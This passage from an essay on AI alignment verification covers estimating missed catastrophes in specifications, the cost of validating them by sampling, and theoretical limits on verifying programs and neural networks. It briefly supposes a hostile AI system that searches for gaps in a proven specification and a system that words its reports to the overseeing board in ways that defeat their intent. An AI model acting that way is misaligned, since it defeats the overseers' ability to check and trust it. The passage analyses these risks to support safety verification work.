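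A third approach is to have two teams write specifications independently. Suppose one team lists 20 catastrophes and the other lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists. Together they have found 23. If the teams worked independently and every catastrophe was equally easy to think of, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, so they have probably missed about one. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The true number is higher if the omitted catastrophes are hard for everyone to think of. Two AI systems trained on much the same text may also omit the same catastrophes.

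The board can also review a specification's consequences, which are often easier to judge than the formula itself. It could ask whether the specification allows the system to cut off the hospital for an hour, or to let the reservoir fall to 10 per cent in August. A verifier can answer such questions exactly, relative to its world model, but the board has to think of the questions and decide whether the answers are acceptable.

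Engineers can settle a disagreement about zlib by consulting the published description of the format, but all four methods of checking an alignment specification end with a person deciding whether a plan, a future or a consequence is acceptable. The board therefore needs its members' judgement to check the specification, even though it wanted a specification partly to avoid relying on that judgement for each plan.

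Using human judgment to check a specification isn't completely circular, because people can judge concrete cases before deployment, with time to consult others, and a proof then applies the result to cases they never looked at. But this validation is weakest where people most need help, such as when a plan's effects take decades or an explanation is persuasive enough to mislead them.

The number of judgements required is also a problem. Suppose the board wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the plans that pass are unacceptable. Reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen plans that pass and find all of them acceptable. At ten minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours. Although the proof may cover every history in the model, the evidence that it proves the right thing would come from a sample, and so would offer little assurance against a hostile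 system that searches for the exceptions.

### What theory says about the remaining step

Even if the board has settled on a property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property that concerns a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others don't.

For example, suppose a water controller runs an arbitrary program P in the background. The controller doses normally while P is running, but opens the chlorine valve completely if P ever stops. It is safe if and only if P never stops. An algorithm that could correctly decide whether any given controller is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

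For neural networks, the question is often decidable but can take impractically long to answer. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. He also cites a 2026 result that an idealised kind of transformer is even harder to verify.

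Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 of these units. Their algorithm could rule out most of the combinations without examining them. Großmann himself says that worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no verifier for highly expressive AI systems can be infallible, complete and fast at once. Restricting the verifier to finite machines doesn't help if it has to cover all of them, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list every statement that holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, though this may take too long. But if the system modifies itself,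 no algorithm can determine in general whether the next version will still be safe. He also argues that having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and would need verifying too.

These theorems concern a verifier that must give the right answer about every system. A board needs only one controller with a proof, so it can reject any controller for which nobody has found one. It will reject some safe controllers, which is a real drawback, but it will never approve an unsafe one if the proofs are sound. General-purpose code is the standard example of something that no algorithm can judge in every case, yet Claude proved that crashes cannot occur at 239 entry points. Developers can make proofs easier to find by designing systems for verification from the start, with small components and simple interfaces.

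Self-modification also seems less of an obstacle, because the board can keep the old version running until the new one comes with its own proof, rather than having to predict whether a future version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses arrangements like this and counts them as sacrifices, since they give up some of the system's generality, the speed of verification or the exactness of the guarantee. He concludes that only a system that has stopped evolving can be certified to stay safe.

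That conclusion seems too strong for some properties. A physical limit, such as a stock of chlorine too small for an overdose, holds no matter how often the software rewrites itself. It is harder to think of a comparable limit for "do what the overseers intend", because any action the system takes could violate that property, including how it words its next report to the board.
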